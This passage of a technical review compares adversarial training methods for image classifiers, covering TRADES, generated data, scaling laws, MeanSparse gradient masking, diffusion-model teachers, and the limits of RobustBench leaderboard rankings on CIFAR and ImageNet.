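| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | TRADES | Real, unlabelled | WRN-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | TRADES | Real, unlabelled | WRN-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | TRADES | 1 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | TRADES | 100 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
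| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | TRADES, beta 5 | 50 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | TRADES, beta 5 | 300 million generated | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Between the top and bottom rows, natural error fell from 15.08% to 6.32% and boundary error from 31.84% to 19.97%. Changing beta alone rarely reduces both.

Generated images also weaken the original argument for the KL term. Many diffusion models can generate images of a chosen class, which then serves as the label, so PGD training could use the same images. Research groups may have kept using TRADES partly because each built on the previous group's settings.

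### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far this approach could go. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images, which can be rewritten as

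$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{r}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{s}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, $L$ is the TRADES loss with beta 5, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. The third remains no matter how large both become, and only better images can reduce it. The formula also predicted the loss well for two generators not used to fit it.

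For a given amount of computation, the formula gives the best network size and number of images. With good generators, both should grow at about the same rate, so someone with 100 times the computation should use a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images.

By this standard, the 2023 record holder was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, almost a point higher. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, and it runs faster.

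Further scaling has poor prospects. The fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their best run used a little over $10^{21}$. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude, and it applies to one family of networks and one training recipe. It is still good evidence that modestly more computation will not solve the problem.

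### Images that no longer fit their labels

The ceiling near 90% may come partly from the test. The 73.71% network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. The people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

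The label problem from the striped line also occurs in photographs. RobustBench keeps the original label after an attack, so a network that doesn't answer "horse" for an attacked photograph of a horse is marked wrong even if people now see something else. If people correctly classified every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the scaling law.

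Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. That figure overstates its accuracy, because the team looked for invalid images only among the network's errors and left in the test any that it classified "correctly". Three people from one team are also a small sample. Even so, up to 7 percentage points of the network's 26.29% robust error may come from perturbations that change what the image shows, and no training loss should be expected to remove that error.

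### MeanSparse and the dispute over first place

Bunzel names a MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 93.60% natural and 75.28% robust accuracy. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone. RobustBench ranks the same network second, because a stronger attack reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after adversarial training, not a training loss. It replaces an internal feature's value with the feature's average when the two are close. This removes small variations, including many that an attacker introduces, and leaves large ones unchanged.

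The operation is also flat near the average, so its gradient there is zero and a gradient attack learns nothing from those features. The stronger attack gets around this by using an approximation with a useful gradient whenever it computes gradients, while the network's actual predictions stay the same. The results on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard follow one pattern:

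| Dataset and base network | Base network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every row, MeanSparse appears to add one to two points of robust accuracy, but the resulting network is actually less robust than the one it started from. The apparent gain came from gradient masking, which AutoAttack's Square Attack warning did not detect.

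### Diffusion models as teachers

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the diffusion model to guide the classifier's training as well as to produce images. They give a frozen diffusion model a slightly noisy copy of each training image and record the activity of one of its inner layers. A small extra network predicts this activity from the classifier's features for the attacked image. The training loss is the usual adversarial loss plus a penalty for prediction error, with weight 1.2. Training takes about 4% longer on CIFAR, and the finished classifier is no slower.

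The baseline is the 2023 recipe, so it again uses TRADES as the adversarial loss, with beta 5 for the wide residual networks. On a WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images, the added penalty raised natural accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17% and robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%. With 50 million images and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), natural accuracy rose from 94.35% to 95.13% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. The transformer's result would rank third on RobustBench, but the newest model there dates from 2024.

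To test the choice of teacher, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images. With a million generated images, robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% achieved without any teacher. Exposure to noise is therefore not enough to make a teacher helpful, and learning to remove the noise seems to produce more useful features.

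### Is TRADES the default loss?

At the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard it is. At least eight of the ten highest entries depend on TRADES or a close variant:

- **TRADES itself.** Five entries use the 2023 recipe or a direct extension of it. Two are from Wang and colleagues, two are from Bartoldson and colleagues, and one changes only the architecture.
- **TRADES plus MeanSparse.** Two entries add the operation to networks from the first group.
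- **A modified KL term.** One entry uses the decoupled loss of Cui and colleagues.

Each of the remaining two combines an ordinary network with a robust one trained on 50 million generated images, the same number as in the 2023 recipe. The CIFAR-100 leaderboard looks similar, with Wang and colleagues first at 42.66% and MeanSparse second, using a modified copy of their network.

Further down the leaderboard, the losses are more varied, and the ranking is a poor guide to their relative merits. The original TRADES network ranks 67th of 98 robust models. A PGD-trained network from Rice and colleagues ranks 65th, with 53.42% robust accuracy, but it is larger and its training stopped at a better point. A TRADES network from Pang and colleagues, which uses that same larger architecture, ranks 61st with 54.39%.

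The top ten entries also provide much less evidence for TRADES than ten independent results would, because they all derive from one recipe. Later groups had good reason to keep its loss, since this made the effect of their own change easy to measure.

### What the loss contributed

Each pair of results below differs mainly in one ingredient, so comparing them gives a rough idea of that ingredient's effect. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The PGD comparison comes from a matched experiment by Gowal and colleagues, and the others come from RobustBench or Huang and colleagues.

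| What changed | Setting | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss: PGD training to TRADES | WRN-28-10, 500,000 unlabelled images | 58.41% to 59.45% | 1.04 |
| Loss: KL to Cui and colleagues' version | WRN-28-10, 20 million generated images | 67.31% to 67.73% | 0.42 |
| Data: unlabelled real images added | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% to 65.87% | 8.73 |
| Data: 1 million to 20 million generated images | WRN-28-10, with longer training | 63.96% to 67.31% | 3.35 |
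| Generator: 2021 recipe to 2023 recipe | WRN-28-10, 1 million generated images | 60.73% to 63.35% | 2.62 |
| Size: PreAct ResNet-18 to WRN-28-10 | 100 million generated images | 58.50% to 63.38% | 4.88 |
| Size: WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated images | 63.38% to 66.10% | 2.72 |
| Architecture: modified residual blocks | WRN-70-16, 50 million generated images | 70.69% to 71.07% | 0.38 |

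The gains are not additive, because larger networks make better use of more data. The generator row also reflects other differences between the two recipes. Still, more data and larger networks each add several points, while changing the loss or refining the architecture adds about one point or less.

More data also raises natural accuracy. The unlabelled images in the third row raised it from 85.29% to 91.10%, while switching from PGD training to TRADES lowered it by 2.57 points in the matched experiment. Someone with limited resources for improving a robust CIFAR-10 classifier should therefore add images before experimenting with losses.

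None of these pairs compares TRADES with PGD training on tens of millions of generated images. The advantage of TRADES might persist at that scale, or it might shrink, since larger perturbations or weight averaging also improve PGD training. The leaderboard can't show which is true, but a single run of the 2023 recipe with the PGD training loss in place of the TRADES loss would.

### ImageNet

TRADES scales to ImageNet. Huang and colleagues used it to train two networks there at a budget of 4/255: ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Both started from weights pretrained without labels on a large image collection. The attack took only three steps, and beta was 10. The smaller budget shrinks the KL term, which may justify the larger beta.

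| Training | ConvNeXt-B, natural / robust | ViT-B/16, natural / robust |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 71.91% / 49.40% | 73.75% / 51.62% |
| With 4 million generated images | 74.40% / 54.34% | 74.67% / 54.88% |
| With the diffusion teacher as well | 76.30% / 56.42% | 76.86% / 55.53% |

These are averages over three runs, and robust accuracy varied by about half a point or less. Even the plain TRADES networks beat the 46.69% average of the 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison. But the experiment has no PGD-trained network with the same starting weights, so it does not show whether TRADES was the better choice. Generated images added 3.3 to 4.9 points, which, as on CIFAR-10, is more than most changes of loss add.

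The highest ImageNet entry in Bunzel's comparison is a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, a large transformer, with 78.80% natural accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Given the CIFAR results, the robust accuracy needs to be checked with the stronger attack before anyone relies on it.

Research on ImageNet has concentrated on architecture, starting weights and scale. Transformers and ConvNeXts normally cut the image into separate patches in a single layer. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced that layer with a short stack of ordinary convolutions. This made the networks more robust, with larger gains against l1 and l2 attacks, which were not used in training. They used adversarial training with only two attack steps.

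*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) describes AdvXL, a framework designed to make adversarial training practical for giant models. A very large vision transformer trained with AdvXL on DataComp-1B, a web collection of more than a billion images, set new AutoAttack records on ImageNet. The result supports the same lesson as the CIFAR-10 work, but with real images instead of generated ones.

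Several practical differences probably explain why TRADES is less dominant on ImageNet, including the extra compute it needs. TRADES requires one more forward and backward pass per batch than PGD training, which adds 9% to the compute with ten attack steps, as on CIFAR, but 25% with three steps and 33% with two. ImageNet runs are already long. An epoch on four high-end processors took Huang and colleagues about 20 minutes on ImageNet, compared with 2 minutes on CIFAR.

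ImageNet also has over a million labelled images, so researchers had less need for a loss that works without labels. Of the 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel counts, 29 used no additional training data. No single ImageNet recipe has been as influential as the 2023 CIFAR recipe, which led almost every later record-setting CIFAR model to use TRADES.

### What a high rank does not show

A network can rank highly on RobustBench and still be fragile outside the stated norm and budget. The WRN-70-16 from Wang and colleagues has 70.69% accuracy under l-infinity attacks of 8/255. Huang and colleagues report 69.78% for it under l2 attacks of 0.5, while the same architecture reached 84.97% when Wang and colleagues trained it against l2 attacks. Networks can also rank differently under the two norms. The modified architecture that raised l-infinity accuracy to 71.07% has a lower l2 accuracy than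 the original, at 68.71%.

Ordinary changes to an image can reduce accuracy more than an attack does. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The normally trained network classified 74.4% correctly, compared with 31.1% for the network from Carmon and colleagues and 22.0% for the PGD-trained network from Rice and colleagues. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the 15 or so corruptions in common use. Designers of camera systems for bad weather would still need to test for fog separately.

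Small differences in rank mean little. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a robust accuracy near 74% is about 0.44 points. Researchers have also chosen methods by their results on these same images for years. Most entries are for a single trained network, so readers cannot tell how much a second run would differ.

Rank also doesn't show how reliable a network's probabilities are. In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues compared the confidence of l-infinity robust networks with their actual accuracy on clean images. The average gap was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network, and the largest was about 70. Most of the robust networks were underconfident, as one would expect when a KL term pulls clean predictions towards attacked ones. Rescaling the scores before the softmax, by a factor chosen on held-out images, removes much of the gap without changing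 any predicted class, so it is worth doing before using the probabilities.
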